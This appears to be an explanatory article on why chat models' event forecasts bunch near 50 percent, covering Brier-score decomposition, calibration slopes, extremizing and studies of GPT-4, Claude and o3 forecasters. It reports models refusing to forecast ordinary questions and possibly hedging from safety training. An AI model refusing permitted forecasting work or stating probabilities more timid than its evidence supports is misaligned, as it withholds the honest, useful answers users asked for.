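# Why chat models' forecasts bunch near 50 percent, and what the hedging shows

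## How to tell a hedged forecast from an honest 50 percent

A chat model is a language model, a program that has learned to predict text, that developers have trained further to answer users in conversation. People can ask it for the probability that a bill will pass, a team will win, or a share price will close above some level on Friday. Since 2023, researchers have compared such forecasts with what happened, mostly using questions from forecasting tournaments and from prediction markets, where traders buy and sell contracts that pay out if an event occurs. Many of the forecasts have been near 50 percent. Developers of forecasting systems tend to attribute this to hedging that the models learn in post-training, the stages of training after the initial learning from text.

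A forecast of 50 percent can be correct, as it is for a fair coin toss. A model hedges when it systematically states probabilities closer to 50 percent than the outcomes, or its own evidence, warrant. To tell whether forecasts clustered near 50 percent are hedged, one needs to know how the events turned out and what evidence the forecaster had. Most of the tools for this come from weather forecasting and medical statistics.

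### How a chat model arrives at a probability

A forecasting question usually has a yes-or-no answer, a closing date and a rule for deciding which answer is correct. Software puts the question and some instructions into a prompt, and in many systems the model can search the news before it answers. *Logically Consistent Accurate Forecasts* (Yuan, Alur and colleagues, 2026), for example, gave OpenAI's GPT-5.1 a search service that returned only articles older than the question, and collected a probability and the supporting reasoning from each run. The model writes its answer, including the number, one fragment of text at a time. A program then extracts the number, so that "I estimate a 20% chance" becomes 0.2, an example from *Aligning LLMs with Human Uncertainty* (Dai, Teehan and colleagues, 2026). This stated probability differs from the probabilities the model computes internally for its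 next word, which researchers with access to them can also turn into a forecast.

This procedure doesn't guarantee that the model calculated its number, and the instructions it was given can change that number. The system prompt in *AlphaBet* (2026), a paper on training forecasting agents, tells the model to distinguish 0.6 from 0.7 and to let the evidence move it away from a "reflexive uniform split" between the options. The model also can't answer "uncertain" and has to express its uncertainty in the probabilities. Yet the same prompt warns that the scoring rule penalizes confident errors most heavily, which is a reason to stay nearer the middle. Such a prompt is evidence of what its designers feared, but it doesn't show how the model would have behaved without it.

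Much of the research on how language models express uncertainty concerns a model's confidence in its answer to a question, such as a sum or a point of history, rather than the probability it gives an event. *What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say* (Sarfati, Tiwari and colleagues, 2026) represents such a prediction as a triplet: an answer, a confidence between 0 and 1, and an outcome that is 1 if the answer proves correct. For a yes-or-no event, one number converts into the other. A forecast of 20 percent is the answer "no" with 80 percent confidence, and a forecast of 50 percent favors neither answer. The conversion fails for an open question, because 50 percent confidence that one team out of many will win a tournament is a bold prediction.

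Dai and colleagues also stress a deeper difference between arithmetic problems and future events. A perfect system would answer every arithmetic problem with full confidence, since the right answer already exists. It would still be uncertain about future events, because part of the uncertainty belongs to the event and no amount of competence removes it.

Some researchers also ask models how sure they are of a forecast as a whole. In *LLM-SoccerArena*, Schröder, Schweisthal and colleagues (2026) had seven models forecast all 104 matches of the 2026 football World Cup. Each model gave probabilities for a home win, a draw and an away win, and separately rated its overall confidence from 0 to 1. The researchers do not treat this rating as the chance that the favoured result is correct, so a model can report high confidence that a match is even. However, Dai and colleagues found such self-reports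 a noisy guide to the size of a model's forecasting errors.

### Scoring three forecasters on the same 100 questions

We can observe whether an event happened but not its true probability, so forecasts have to be scored over many questions. *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability* (Brier, 1950) proposed the measure that is still most often used. It is the average squared difference between the forecast and the outcome, where the outcome is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. Lower scores are better.

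Suppose we have 100 questions, 50 about kinds of events that happen 80 percent of the time and 50 about kinds that happen 20 percent of the time. If the outcomes match these rates exactly, 40 of the likely events and 10 of the unlikely ones will happen.

Suppose two forecasters sort 100 questions in the same way, into 50 likely events and 50 unlikely ones, and 40 of the likely events and 10 of the unlikely ones happen. The first forecaster says 80 percent for every likely event and 20 percent for every unlikely one. On the likely events she is off by 0.2 forty times and by 0.8 ten times, so her squared errors add up to 40 × 0.04 + 10 × 0.64 = 8. The unlikely events add another 8 by symmetry, and 16 over 100 questions gives a Brier score of 0.16. The second forecaster says 60 and 40 percent instead. His squared errors add up to 40 × 0.16 + 10 × 0.36 = 10 on each half, which gives a score of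 0.20. Someone who says 50 percent every time is always off by 0.5 and scores 0.25.

The Brier score does not reward caution as such. If an event has probability q and the forecaster states p, the expected penalty is (p − q)² + q(1 − q). The second term does not depend on p, so forecasters do best by stating what they believe. Statisticians call a score with this property proper. Hedging adds (p − q)² to the expected penalty, so saying 60 percent when the chance is 80 percent adds 0.04, while saying 75 percent adds only 0.0025. Because mild hedging changes the Brier score so little, researchers who report only that score can miss it.

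The three forecasters differ in several qualities that people don't usually separate when they call a forecast good. One is calibration, which means that stated probabilities match frequencies, so events given 70 percent happen about 70 percent of the time. The 80/20 forecaster is calibrated. The 60/40 forecaster is not, because 80 percent of the events he gave 60 percent came true. He is underconfident, meaning his forecasts are too close to 50 percent. The always-50 forecaster is also calibrated, because exactly half of the 100 events happened. A forecaster can therefore be calibrated without telling us anything about any particular question.

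Sharpness measures how far forecasts are from 50 percent, whether or not they are right. The 80/20 forecaster's forecasts are 30 points away, and the 60/40 forecaster's are 10. Resolution measures how well forecasts separate events that happen often from events that happen rarely. The two forecasters have equal resolution because they sort the questions into the same two groups. *LLM-based Agents for Forecasting and Prediction* (Xu, Tang and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the field, adopts the aim, from statistics, of making forecasts as sharp as possible while keeping them calibrated. Without the calibration condition, a forecaster could meet that aim just by making every forecast extreme.

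### Murphy's split of the Brier score

Murphy (1973), in *A New Vector Partition of the Probability Score*, showed how to divide the Brier score into parts that correspond to these qualities:

Brier score = reliability − resolution + uncertainty

To compute them, sort the N forecasts into groups that share the same stated value. Group k contains nₖ forecasts of value Pₖ, and a share fₖ of its events came true; across all questions the share is f. Then:

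- reliability = Σ (nₖ/N)(Pₖ − fₖ)²
- resolution = Σ (nₖ/N)(fₖ − f)²
- uncertainty = f(1 − f)

Despite its name, reliability here is a penalty, and it is zero for a perfectly calibrated forecaster. Uncertainty is a property of the questions and, as the weather scientists Zhu and Ebert say in their notes on the method, has nothing to do with forecast quality. In the example f is one half, so uncertainty is 0.25 for every forecaster. The table adds a fourth forecaster, who sorts the questions correctly but is overconfident (too far from 50 percent) and forecasts 95 and 5 percent.

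| Forecaster | Reliability | Resolution | Uncertainty | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80/20 | 0 | 0.09 | 0.25 | 0.16 |
| 60/40 | 0.04 | 0.09 | 0.25 | 0.20 |
| Always 50 | 0 | 0 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 95/5 | 0.0225 | 0.09 | 0.25 | 0.1825 |

Siegert, in *Simplifying and generalising Murphy's Brier score decomposition*, interprets reliability and resolution without sums of squares. He replaces each stated probability with the frequency with which events in its group happened, then scores the forecasts again. Reliability is the resulting improvement in score. For the 60/40 forecaster, the score drops from 0.20 to 0.16, so reliability is 0.04. Resolution is how much better the corrected forecasts score than a constant forecast of the overall frequency, here 0.25 − 0.16 = 0.09. Zhu and Ebert note that, in principle, a statistical correction can always repair reliability but cannot improve resolution.

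The usual correction multiplies a forecast's log-odds, the logarithm of p/(1 − p), by a correction coefficient. The log-odds are zero at 50 percent, 0.405 at 60 percent and 1.386 at 80 percent, while 40 and 20 percent are −0.405 and −1.386. Multiplying the 60/40 forecaster's log-odds by 1.386/0.405, or about 3.4, turns his 60s into 80s and his 40s into 20s. The 95/5 forecaster needs a coefficient of about 0.47, which moves her forecasts closer to 50 percent. No coefficient helps the always-50 forecaster, because any multiple of zero is zero. Adding a constant would shift all his forecasts to the same new number, and no rule that uses only the stated number can separate 100 identical forecasts into two groups.

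Extremizing pushes forecasts away from 50 percent by a fixed rule, usually one with a coefficient above 1. The investment firm Bridgewater used it in its 2025 forecasting system. Extremizing improves accuracy only if the forecaster could tell likely events from unlikely ones but gave probabilities too close to 50 percent.

Real data show a similar pattern. Dai and colleagues took forecasts by Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 on 1,614 questions from the platforms Metaculus and Polymarket and applied Platt scaling, a two-parameter correction they had fitted on earlier questions. The Brier score improved from 0.146 to 0.129. The AUC, the chance that an event that happened had received a higher forecast than one that did not, stayed at 0.723, just as it is 0.80 for the 80/20, 60/40 and 95/5 forecasters in the worked example. The correction here fixed overconfidence rather than hedging, but in both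 cases it changes the forecasts without changing their order. A correction also has to suit the questions. On a third platform, Kalshi, the same kind of correction made the calibration of another model, Qwen3-32B, worse.

### Four reasons for a cluster near the middle

In Xu and colleagues' notation, an event forecast is the probability of the event given the information available before a decision. Two honest forecasters with different information can therefore give different numbers for the same event, and an honest 50 percent can have more than one cause. Four causes matter for chat models, and they can occur together in one set of answers.

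- The questions are evenly balanced. Whether a share will close higher tomorrow than today is close to a coin flip for nearly everyone, and a benchmark with many such questions will draw many honest answers near 50.
- The model lacks information. The always-50 forecaster may simply be unable to tell likely questions from unlikely ones. Given what he knows, 50 percent is then correct.
- The model hedges. Like the 60/40 forecaster it has the information to separate the questions, and it states numbers nearer the middle than that information supports.
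- The model uses 50 as a default number, a way of writing "don't know" in a field that accepts only figures. No weighing of the event lies behind it.

A default forecast of 50 percent matches an honest admission of ignorance only when about half of the events in question happen. A forecaster who knows only the base rate, meaning how often events of the same kind have happened, should state that rate. *Can LLMs Predict the Future?* (Li, Li and Cong, 2026) uses 3,000 resolved questions from Polymarket. For those that resolved from mid-2025 onwards, a constant forecast at the actual frequency scores 0.216, which by Murphy's formula means that about 32 or 68 percent of the answers were "yes". A constant forecast of 50 percent would have scored 0.25. When a question has three possible results, as a football match does, an even split gives each a third, so a forecaster who gives one of them 50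 percent is already favoring it.

### Which data separate the causes

The most direct test for hedging is to estimate the correction coefficient from outcomes. Medical statisticians routinely do this for predictions of disease, and they call the coefficient the calibration slope. *Risk prediction models for selection of lung cancer screening candidates* describes the procedure as a logistic regression of what happened on the log-odds of the predictions, with no other predictors. According to the review *Natural language processing in low back pain and spine diseases*, a slope above 1 means the predictions are too moderate, and a slope below 1 means they are too extreme. The regression's intercept measures a general lean towards "yes" or "no".

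Estimating the calibration slope takes a lot of data. *First-Trimester Gestational Diabetes Mellitus Risk Prediction with Machine Learning Techniques* reports a slope of 0.56, with a 95 percent interval from 0.11 to 1.09, on a test set of 160 women, 23 of whom had the disease. A slope of 0.56 indicates marked overconfidence, but the interval includes 1, the slope for perfect calibration. Studies that test chat models on a few dozen questions have the same problem.

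Even a precisely estimated coefficient can fail to detect 50s given by default. Suppose the 80/20 forecaster loses interest and answers 50 percent on 20 of the 100 questions, ten she would have given 80 percent and ten she would have given 20 percent. Her Brier score worsens from 0.16 to 0.178, but the fitted coefficient remains exactly 1 because a 50 percent forecast has log-odds of zero and doesn't affect the fit. Forecasts near 50 percent can also be overconfident. If events given 60 percent happen 52 percent of the time, and events given 40 percent happen 48 percent of the time, the coefficient is about 0.2 and the forecaster is overconfident. A coefficient above 1 shows that a forecaster is underconfident, but not why. Attributing the underconfidence to tuning requires comparing the same model before and after tuning.

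One way to check the cluster is to count how many of the events with forecasts between, say, 45 and 55 percent happened. If only one in ten did, the forecasts were wrong for that group, and a default is a likely explanation. If about half did, there are three possible explanations: balanced questions, missing information, or a default that happened to fit. Telling these apart requires splitting the cluster by something the model did not use, such as other people's forecasts. In the worked example, anyone who knows the two kinds of question can split the always-50 pile into two halves, one that comes true 80 percent of the time and one 20 percent, which rules out balanced questions.

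Human forecasts show that the questions Dai and colleagues used were plainly not coin flips in general. The crowd's average forecast scored 0.061 with an AUC of 0.958, far ahead of every model in the study. The comparison is somewhat unfair because the Polymarket part of the crowd's record consists of prices that moved as news came in.

Li and colleagues probably go too far in calling their models' forecasts "hedged". They gave Claude and Qwen models only the text of each question, with no search, and concluded that the four Claude models converge on the same "hedged predictions" for newer events. Their Murphy split for Claude Opus on those events has a reliability of 0.012, a resolution of 0.034 and an uncertainty of 0.215, which makes a Brier score of 0.193. Perfect recalibration would lower the score only to 0.181. Even that 0.012 may not come from hedging, because the reliability term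 squares the errors and so doesn't show whether the forecasts were too timid or too bold. The model mostly lacked resolution, as one would expect of a forecaster that has read no news. The models' errors on newer events are also strongly correlated, at 0.75 on average within the Claude family, which the researchers interpret as a shared strategy of hedging towards base rates. But models that are missing the same information would also produce correlated errors.

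Another test is to ask the same questions again with more evidence. If the model merely lacked information, its forecasts should move away from 50 percent, and the outcomes should support the more confident forecasts. If the questions are balanced, the forecasts should mostly stay where they were. A hedging model moves in the right direction but not far enough, so its coefficient remains above 1. A model that says 50 percent by default would keep saying it even when the evidence should change its forecast. Schröder and colleagues ran a version of this comparison on football matches. Forecasts made with web search beat forecasts made without it on the same matches, but by only 0.023 in Brier score. The gain could be small because there is little to learn before kick-off, or because the models made poor use of what they found. We can't tell which from the score difference alone, without knowing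 how far the individual forecasts moved and whether they were calibrated afterwards.

Forecasts can be checked before any outcome is known by testing whether answers to related questions obey the rules of probability. Yuan and colleagues did this with their GPT-5.1 forecaster, asking it each question separately. Forecasts for an event and its opposite must add up to 100 percent, so a forecaster that defaults to 50 always passes. Forecasts for three or more outcomes, exactly one of which must occur, must also add up to 100, but three default 50s make 150. Partial hedging fails this test too. A forecaster who believes the chances are 80, 10 and 10 percent and shrinks them as the 60/40 forecaster does will state about 60, 34 and 34, which add up to 128. The GPT-5.1 forecaster's squared error was 0.047 on opposites and 0.224 on the larger sets. A pull towards 50 would produce that pattern, but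 so could ordinary noise, which can build up as more forecasts are added together. Whether the sums were above or below 100 would be better evidence of hedging than the size of the errors.

### Why one forecast proves nothing

Suppose a model gives an event 60 percent and the event happens. This is very weak evidence that the model hedged. If the forecast was honest, the event had a 60 percent chance of happening. If the model hedged and the real chance was 80 percent, the outcome favours hedging by a ratio of only 80 to 60. Ten such forecasts are not much better, because an honest forecaster would see eight or more of the events happen about one time in six. With 50 such forecasts, an honest forecaster would see 40 or more happen well under 1 percent of the time, so that result would be a serious reason to suspect hedging.

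A large sample does not help if its questions were selected by how they resolved. *LLM-as-a-Prophet* (2025), a study of models on prediction-market questions, compares the models' probabilities with market prices on markets that resolved "yes". The models' probabilities were mostly lower than the market's, even though the prompts included market data, and Meta's Llama 4 Scout rarely gave extreme probabilities even where traders were nearly certain. *LLM-as-a-Prophet* interprets this as systematic conservatism, but among events that happened, a higher probability always looks better. In the worked example, the overconfident 95/5 forecaster gave the 50 events that came true an average of 77 percent, while the perfectly calibrated 80/20 forecaster gave them 68 percent, even though the 80/20 forecaster has the better Brier score. The comparison shows that the models were mostly below the market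 on those contracts, but finding out whether they were too low would require including contracts that traders priced just as highly and that resolved "no".

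## GPT-4 against human forecasters, 2023–2024: the first tests for bunching near 50 percent

Early evidence on whether tuning pulls forecasts towards 50 percent came from a tournament that the forecasting site Metaculus ran from July to October 2023, in which 843 people took part. Schoenegger and Park (2023), in *Large Language Model Prediction Capabilities*, entered GPT-4, then OpenAI's most capable model. They used the 23 of the tournament's 51 questions that had a yes-or-no answer, such as whether India's Chandrayaan-3 mission would land a rover on the moon and whether Ukraine would regain central Bakhmut by the end of September.

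For each question, the researchers opened a new chat, told GPT-4 to act as a superforecaster (someone with an exceptional forecasting record), and pasted in the background text and resolution rules from Metaculus. GPT-4 forecast each question only once and could not search the news, so they compared its forecast with the median human forecast at the end of the same day, before people had revised their numbers. For some questions the prompt also included the crowd's median, so GPT-4's forecasts were not fully independent of the crowd's.

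GPT-4 had a Brier score of 0.20, compared with 0.07 for the human median forecast. The human median was on the correct side of 50 percent on 22 of the 23 questions, and GPT-4 was on 16. GPT-4's score did not differ significantly from the 0.25 a forecaster would get by always saying 50 percent (p = 0.23).

GPT-4's squared errors varied widely from question to question, with a standard deviation of 0.18, so it wasn't answering 50 percent every time. With that much variation and only 23 questions, its long-run score could plausibly be anywhere from about 0.12, which would be very good, to 0.28, which would be worse than always answering 50 percent.

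### Testing the spread around 50 percent

Schoenegger and Park suggested that reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which tunes a model towards answers that people rate highly, might pull its forecasts towards 50 percent. To check, they divided the standard deviation of the forecasts by the midpoint, 50, and got 42 percent for GPT-4 and 58 percent for the crowd. GPT-4's forecasts were less spread out in this sample, with a standard deviation of about 21 percentage points, compared with 29 for the crowd.

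They then used Levene's test, which checks whether two sets of numbers are equally spread out. The test measures each forecast's distance from a chosen centre, here 50 percent. It then compares the difference between the two groups' average distances with the variation inside each group. This gives a ratio, F, which tends to be around 1 when the groups differ only by chance. The researchers got F = 0.54 and p = 0.47. If GPT-4's forecasts and the crowd's were really equally far from 50 percent on average, samples of this size would show a difference at least this large almost half the time.

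They correctly concluded that their data did not support the midpoint hypothesis, but the data could not have excluded it either. If the distances from 50 within each group were spread evenly between 0 and 50, their standard deviation would be about 14 points. With that standard deviation and 23 forecasts per group, the average distances would have to differ by roughly 8 points for the difference to be statistically significant. If a model's forecasts were on average 6 points closer to 50 than the crowd's, the test would miss the difference about 70 percent of the time. The test also treated the 46 forecasts as unrelated, although GPT-4 and the crowd had answered the same questions. Comparing them question by question would probably have made smaller differences detectable.

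More questions would have given a more precise estimate of the spread of GPT-4's forecasts, but a narrower spread than the humans' wouldn't by itself show hedging. The human forecasters could read the news and GPT-4 couldn't, so its forecasts should have stayed closer to 50 percent than theirs even without hedging. Schoenegger and Park also couldn't have traced any hedging to RLHF, because they had no untuned version of GPT-4 for comparison.

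The published figures allow a rough check for hedging. When forecasts are calibrated, the expected squared error, p(1 − p), equals 0.25 minus the squared distance of p from one half. A calibrated forecaster with GPT-4's spread of 21 points would expect a Brier score of about 0.25 − 0.21², or 0.206. GPT-4 scored 0.20, so its forecasts were about as accurate as calibrated forecasts with that spread would be. The same calculation for the crowd gives about 0.17, but the crowd scored 0.07. The human median therefore looked underconfident on these questions, though 23 outcomes are too few to be sure.

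### Twelve models and a lean towards "yes"

In *Wisdom of the Silicon Crowd*, Schoenegger, Tuminauskaite and colleagues (2024) collected a larger set of forecasts to test whether models' errors partly cancel out when one takes the median of many forecasts, as people's errors do. They gave twelve models, including GPT-4, Anthropic's Claude 2 and Meta's Llama-2-70B, the 31 yes-or-no questions from a tournament that ran on Metaculus from October 2023 to January 2024. They asked each model every question three times and obtained 1,007 forecasts; the rest were missing because of technical failures or refusals.

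The pooled median scored 0.20, which beat the always-50 baseline and was not significantly different from the human median of 0.19. However, the test could rule out only differences of more than about 0.08 in Brier score, a wide margin. The human crowd had also done much worse than the 0.07 of the summer tournament, so it was easier to match.

The researchers published the full distribution of the models' answers, which shows where the forecasts bunched.

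| Stated probability | Forecasts | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Below 10% | 26 | 2.6% |
| 10–39% | 159 | 15.8% |
| 40–49% | 93 | 9.2% |
| 50% | 38 | 3.8% |
| 51–59% | 73 | 7.2% |
| 60–70% | 416 | 41.3% |
| 71–90% | 164 | 16.3% |
| Above 90% | 38 | 3.8% |

The models' most common answer was 60 percent, which they gave 149 times. They gave 50 percent 38 times, so any default number they had was not 50. Only about 6 percent of answers were below 10 percent or above 90 percent. The forecasts bunched just above the middle, in the range people would call "fairly likely".

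The average forecast was 57 percent, but 14 of the 31 events, or 45 percent, happened. Schoenegger and colleagues compare this to acquiescence bias, the tendency of survey respondents to agree with a statement regardless of its content. The reported test statistic for the lean above 50 percent, t = 86.2, is too large. It matches a comparison with zero, whereas a comparison with 50 gives about 11. Even 11 exaggerates the evidence, because the test treats 1,007 answers to 31 questions as independent. Still, most of the answers were above 50 percent, though most of the questions resolved "no".

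The models also preferred round numbers. The prompt allowed up to two decimal places, but 86 percent of the answers were multiples of five, and no model gave 49 or 51 percent. Human forecasters also round, which makes any count of exact 50s harder to interpret. A forecaster who used the whole scale would presumably have given 48 or 52 for some of the 38.

Pooling made the forecasts even more moderate. The squared error of the pooled median ranged from 0.04 to 0.49 across the questions, so the median never went below 20 percent or above 80 percent. One question was whether Israel would carry out and openly acknowledge a deadly attack on Iran before 2024. The event did not happen, and the errors imply that the pooled models had given it a 40 percent chance, while the human crowd had given it at most 7 percent. A median can be moderate even when some individual forecasts are not, because it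 discards the extremes on both sides.

Schoenegger and colleagues describe most of the models as overconfident, meaning that the models gave events higher probabilities than the outcomes justified. Someone who says 65 percent for events that happen 45 percent of the time is overconfident in this sense, even though 65 is fairly close to 50. Such forecasts are also too far from 50, since they are on the wrong side of it. The score calculation from the previous tournament also suggests overconfidence. A calibrated forecaster with the models' average and spread would expect a Brier score of about 0.20, and the twelve models averaged 0.23. Without Coral, Cohere's model, which scored 0.38, the average is 0.21, only slightly worse than expected.

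Of the individual models, GPT-4 had the best Brier score, 0.15, but its calibration penalty was 0.075, compared with 0.027 for Falcon-180B, whose Brier score was 0.21. GPT-4 apparently separated likely from unlikely events better than Falcon-180B but gave them less well-calibrated probabilities, as a hedging forecaster would. However, an overconfident forecaster could have the same penalty, and with 31 questions divided among several bins, chance alone can produce a sizeable one.

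### A system that read the news

These results could not show whether the models were cautious or merely uninformed. In *Approaching Human-Level Forecasting with Language Models*, Halawi, Zhang and colleagues (2024) reduced the difference in information between model and humans by building a news search system around GPT-4. For each question, the system generated search queries, retrieved articles published before a chosen date, discarded the irrelevant ones and summarized the rest. Two versions of GPT-4, one of them further trained on forecasts that had beaten the human crowd, then argued for and against the event and gave probabilities. The system averaged six forecasts, giving less weight to the one furthest from the median.

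On 914 test questions from five forecasting platforms, the system scored 0.179 and the human crowd 0.149 (lower is better). Without news retrieval or the extra training, the system scored 0.206. Adding retrieval alone improved that to 0.186.

The researchers looked for the system's strengths and weaknesses on a separate set of 840 validation questions, which they had also used to choose prompts and settings. When the crowd's forecast was between 30 and 70 percent, the system did much better than the crowd, scoring 0.199 against the crowd's 0.246. The crowd's score was hardly better than always saying 50 percent would earn, so there was plenty of room for improvement.

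That advantage almost disappeared on the test questions, where the scores were 0.238 and 0.240. The gap of 0.002 is smaller than the standard error of either score. One possible reason is that the model already knew some of the validation answers, since those questions had all resolved before June 2023 and the newer GPT-4 version's training data ran until April 2023. When Halawi and colleagues asked it directly about past questions from their training and validation sets, it gave the right outcome for 39 percent of those on politics and government, even though it could answer "I don't know". The test questions are the better guide because they all dated from June 2023 or later. The system roughly matched an unsure crowd on them.

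### Right side of 50, worse Brier score

The system did worse than the crowd on questions where the crowd was nearly certain. It rarely gave low probabilities, and Halawi and colleagues suspected that it was hedging because of safety training, the part of post-training meant to keep a model from giving harmful answers. As evidence, they reported that on validation questions where the crowd was within 5 points of 0 or 100 percent, the system had "7% higher accuracy" but a Brier score that was worse by 0.04.

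Accuracy here is the share of forecasts on the correct side of 50 percent. It does not depend on how far a forecast is from 50, so a model can hedge heavily without losing accuracy, even as its Brier score gets worse.

Suppose a crowd gives its answer to each of 100 questions a probability of 97 percent and is wrong on 8 of them. Its Brier score is 0.92 × 0.0009 + 0.08 × 0.9409, or about 0.076. A system that is right on 99 of the questions but gives each answer a probability of 66 percent scores 0.99 × 0.1156 + 0.01 × 0.4356, or about 0.119. The system's accuracy is 7 percentage points higher than the crowd's, but its Brier score is about 0.04 worse.

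The example reproduces both reported differences, but only with a crowd that is wrong far too often. People who are 97 percent sure should be wrong on about 3 questions in 100, so nobody could be 7 points more accurate than they are. Halawi and colleagues describe the crowd as well calibrated, and in their sentence they don't specify what the system's accuracy was higher than, though the crowd is the natural reading. If that reading is right, the crowd must have been on the wrong side in at least 6 or 7 percent of these cases, when its forecasts implied at most a 5 percent chance of that. The 7 percent figure is therefore weak evidence, although the general point about the two measures stands.

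The researchers also found the system well calibrated, which is a further puzzle. Most of its remaining calibration error was underconfidence. Events with forecasts near 0 percent happened even less often than predicted, and events with forecasts near 100 percent happened even more often. But standard recalibration methods did not improve its score.

A system can be calibrated overall and still give forecasts too close to 50 percent on the questions where the crowd is sure. Suppose it gives 20 percent to 100 events, of which 50 really have a 2 percent chance and 50 have a 38 percent chance. About 20 events will happen, so the forecasts are calibrated. A crowd that can tell the two groups apart will be much more accurate than the system on the first 50. Lowering all the forecasts would make the system more accurate on that group but less accurate on the other. The 20 percent forecasts count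 as hedged only if the system could have told the two groups apart using the articles it retrieved.

Halawi and colleagues give an example in which the evidence was available. Their system was asked whether Kevin McCarthy, the former Speaker of the US House of Representatives, would resign from Congress by November 30, 2023. On the final day, the crowd forecast was 1 percent. The system's forecast was 20 percent, even though it had retrieved articles from that day reporting that he had made no announcement. Its written reasoning included a warning against being "excessively confident in either direction" and a discussion of McCarthy's fundraising and influence, but no mention that the deadline was that day. The 20 percent forecast could be caution from safety training, but it could just as well be a failure to take the date into account.

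### Other explanations for the missing low forecasts

Halawi and colleagues suggested safety training as a possible explanation but did not test it by comparing tuned and untuned versions of a model. They had some reason to suspect it, because without the full system, models often refused to forecast at all. On a sample of 200 questions, even the best of four longer prompts averaged 88 refusals. The researchers resorted to a short prompt that told models in capital letters to give a number under all circumstances, and to fall back on the base rate if they could not answer. A model that has learned to avoid committing itself might choose a moderate number when it is told not to refuse.

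But parts of the system itself, such as averaging, could also have kept its forecasts from being very low. If five of the six forecasts are 2 percent and the other is 20 percent, the system's weighted average is 3.5 percent. Forecasts near zero have little room to err in the opposite direction and cancel this out.

The extra training may have contributed too. The researchers kept only forecasts that had beaten the crowd, and to prevent overconfidence they dropped any that differed from the crowd's by more than 15 points. If the crowd gives an event a 2 percent chance and it doesn't happen, only a forecast below 2 percent beats the crowd. Models rarely made such forecasts, so the training data probably contained few confident, correct forecasts of near-certain outcomes.

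The system did not always stay near 50 percent. It gave a 95 percent chance that the film *Barbie* would earn at least twice as much as *Oppenheimer* on their opening weekend, after mistaking projections in the news for results. The crowd's forecast was 73 percent, and *Barbie* fell short of twice *Oppenheimer*'s earnings. On the question about an Israeli attack on Iran, one of the system's models gave 15 percent, compared with 40 percent from the pooled models without the system's news search. These are selected examples and the forecasts may date from different days, so they show only that GPT-4 could give forecasts well away from 50 percent in both directions.

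### Do forecasts move enough when news arrives?

The McCarthy forecast suggests that a model might start from a reasonable number and then fail to adjust it enough as evidence accumulates. Halawi and colleagues had their system forecast each question at up to five dates while it was open. On the validation questions, the system beat the crowd at the first three dates but lost at the last two, because its score improved more slowly than the crowd's. They suggested that it kept hedging as the evidence became more decisive. But on the test questions the system was already behind at the first three dates, scoring 0.186 against the crowd's 0.162 (lower is better), so a slow response to late news cannot be the whole explanation.

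Schoenegger and colleagues tested updating more directly. They had GPT-4 and Claude 2 forecast the 31 tournament questions, then gave them the human median and let them revise. Both models' Brier scores improved, GPT-4's from 0.17 to about 0.14 and Claude 2's from 0.22 to about 0.15. The further a model was from the crowd, the more it moved, with correlations of 0.88 and 0.87. These correlations don't show whether the models moved far enough, because the correlation would be 1 whether a model always moved a tenth of the way to the crowd or nine tenths.

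Averaging a model's original forecast with the human median scored 0.12, better than either model's own revision. Averaging always moves the forecast halfway to the median. The models therefore used the median less well than this fixed rule did, but they might have moved too little on some questions and too much on others.

*Do Language Models Update their Forecasts with New Information?* (Yuan, Ding and Vlachos, 2025) most directly addresses how far models move their forecasts in response to news. The researchers matched Metaculus questions with news articles to make 1,613 pairs. A model forecast each question as of the day it opened, then again as of a later date with a news headline in the prompt. The researchers compared the change in the model's forecast with the change in the human crowd's forecast over the same period. They used the crowd rather than the outcome because a good forecaster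 can correctly raise a probability from 10 to 20 percent for an event that then doesn't happen.

They concluded that the models' shifts were "heavily underresponsive". On average, the models' forecasts were also further from the crowd's after the models read the news than before, as happens when the crowd's forecast moves and the models' forecasts do not. Giving the models all the news up to the later date, rather than only the latest item, did not consistently help and often reduced the larger models' agreement with the crowd. Showing them the human forecast did not help either, although GPT-4 and Claude 2 had been able to use such forecasts.

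This result may not apply to the larger systems that people use for forecasting, because the six models were small, with between 1.5 and 8 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model). The researchers chose each article by its similarity to a comment on Metaculus, so the crowd may have been reacting to something the model never saw. They also rescaled the crowd's probabilities with a formula that turns complete certainty into 0.73, which distorts comparisons of magnitude.

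The answer scale is probably the biggest problem. The models had to answer with a whole number from 1 to 10, with 5 labelled as a 50-50 chance. The scale couldn't record a move from 50 to 54 percent, so a forecaster making that move would most likely have repeated the same number. The scoring counted even the smallest movement in the crowd's forecast as a change, so a model that repeated its number would get no credit for nearly agreeing. Some of the models' apparent slowness to update must come from this.

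Yuan, Ding and Vlachos also report that models often got the direction right, but their figures are less encouraging. When the researchers inferred the direction (up, down or no change) from a model's two stated probabilities, it matched the crowd's in only 22 to 35 percent of cases. Asking directly whether the news should raise the forecast, lower it or leave it alone worked better. The best model on the direct question was an 8-billion-parameter version of Llama with extra training in reasoning. It agreed with the crowd 49 percent of the time, compared with 34 percent when it had to give probabilities, so it could judge what a headline meant for a question somewhat better than its probabilities reflected.

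## OpenAI's o3 in Bridgewater's forecasting system, 2025: pushing forecasts away from 50 percent

In 2024, Halawi and colleagues found that standard recalibration did not improve their GPT-4 system's score. The following year, the investment firm Bridgewater reported that recalibration did improve the score of its own system. Alur, Stadie and colleagues (2025) describe that system in *AIA Forecaster*. It runs mainly on o3, an OpenAI model that works through a problem at length before it answers. They write that language models "hedge too much and are too cautious", and consider RLHF the likely cause. To correct for this, they push every forecast away from 50 percent with a fixed formula.

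The formula made the system more accurate. This is weaker evidence of hedging than it seems, because the average of several unhedged forecasts can also be too close to 50 percent.

### Ten forecasts, a supervisor and a correction

For each question, the system runs ten copies of the model, called agents, which do not see each other's work. Each agent chooses its own search terms, reads the results, searches again if needed, and then writes a probability with its reasons. Alur and colleagues measured the effect of search using 498 questions from ForecastBench, a public benchmark of yes-or-no questions from prediction markets and regularly updated datasets. The average of ten forecasts had a Brier score of 0.1230 without search and 0.1140 with it.

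Bridgewater's system averages ten runs because single runs are unstable. An agent may miss an important article, rely on the wrong base rate, or give an odd number for no visible reason. A single run picked at random scored 0.1182.

An eleventh copy, the supervisor, reads the ten explanations, looks for disagreements, and runs further searches to settle them. It then proposes a new forecast and rates its confidence in the change as high, medium or low. The system adopts the new forecast only if the rating is high, and otherwise keeps the average. This method scored 0.1125. When the model combined the ten forecasts without new searches, it gave too much weight to outliers and scored 0.1168, worse than the plain average.

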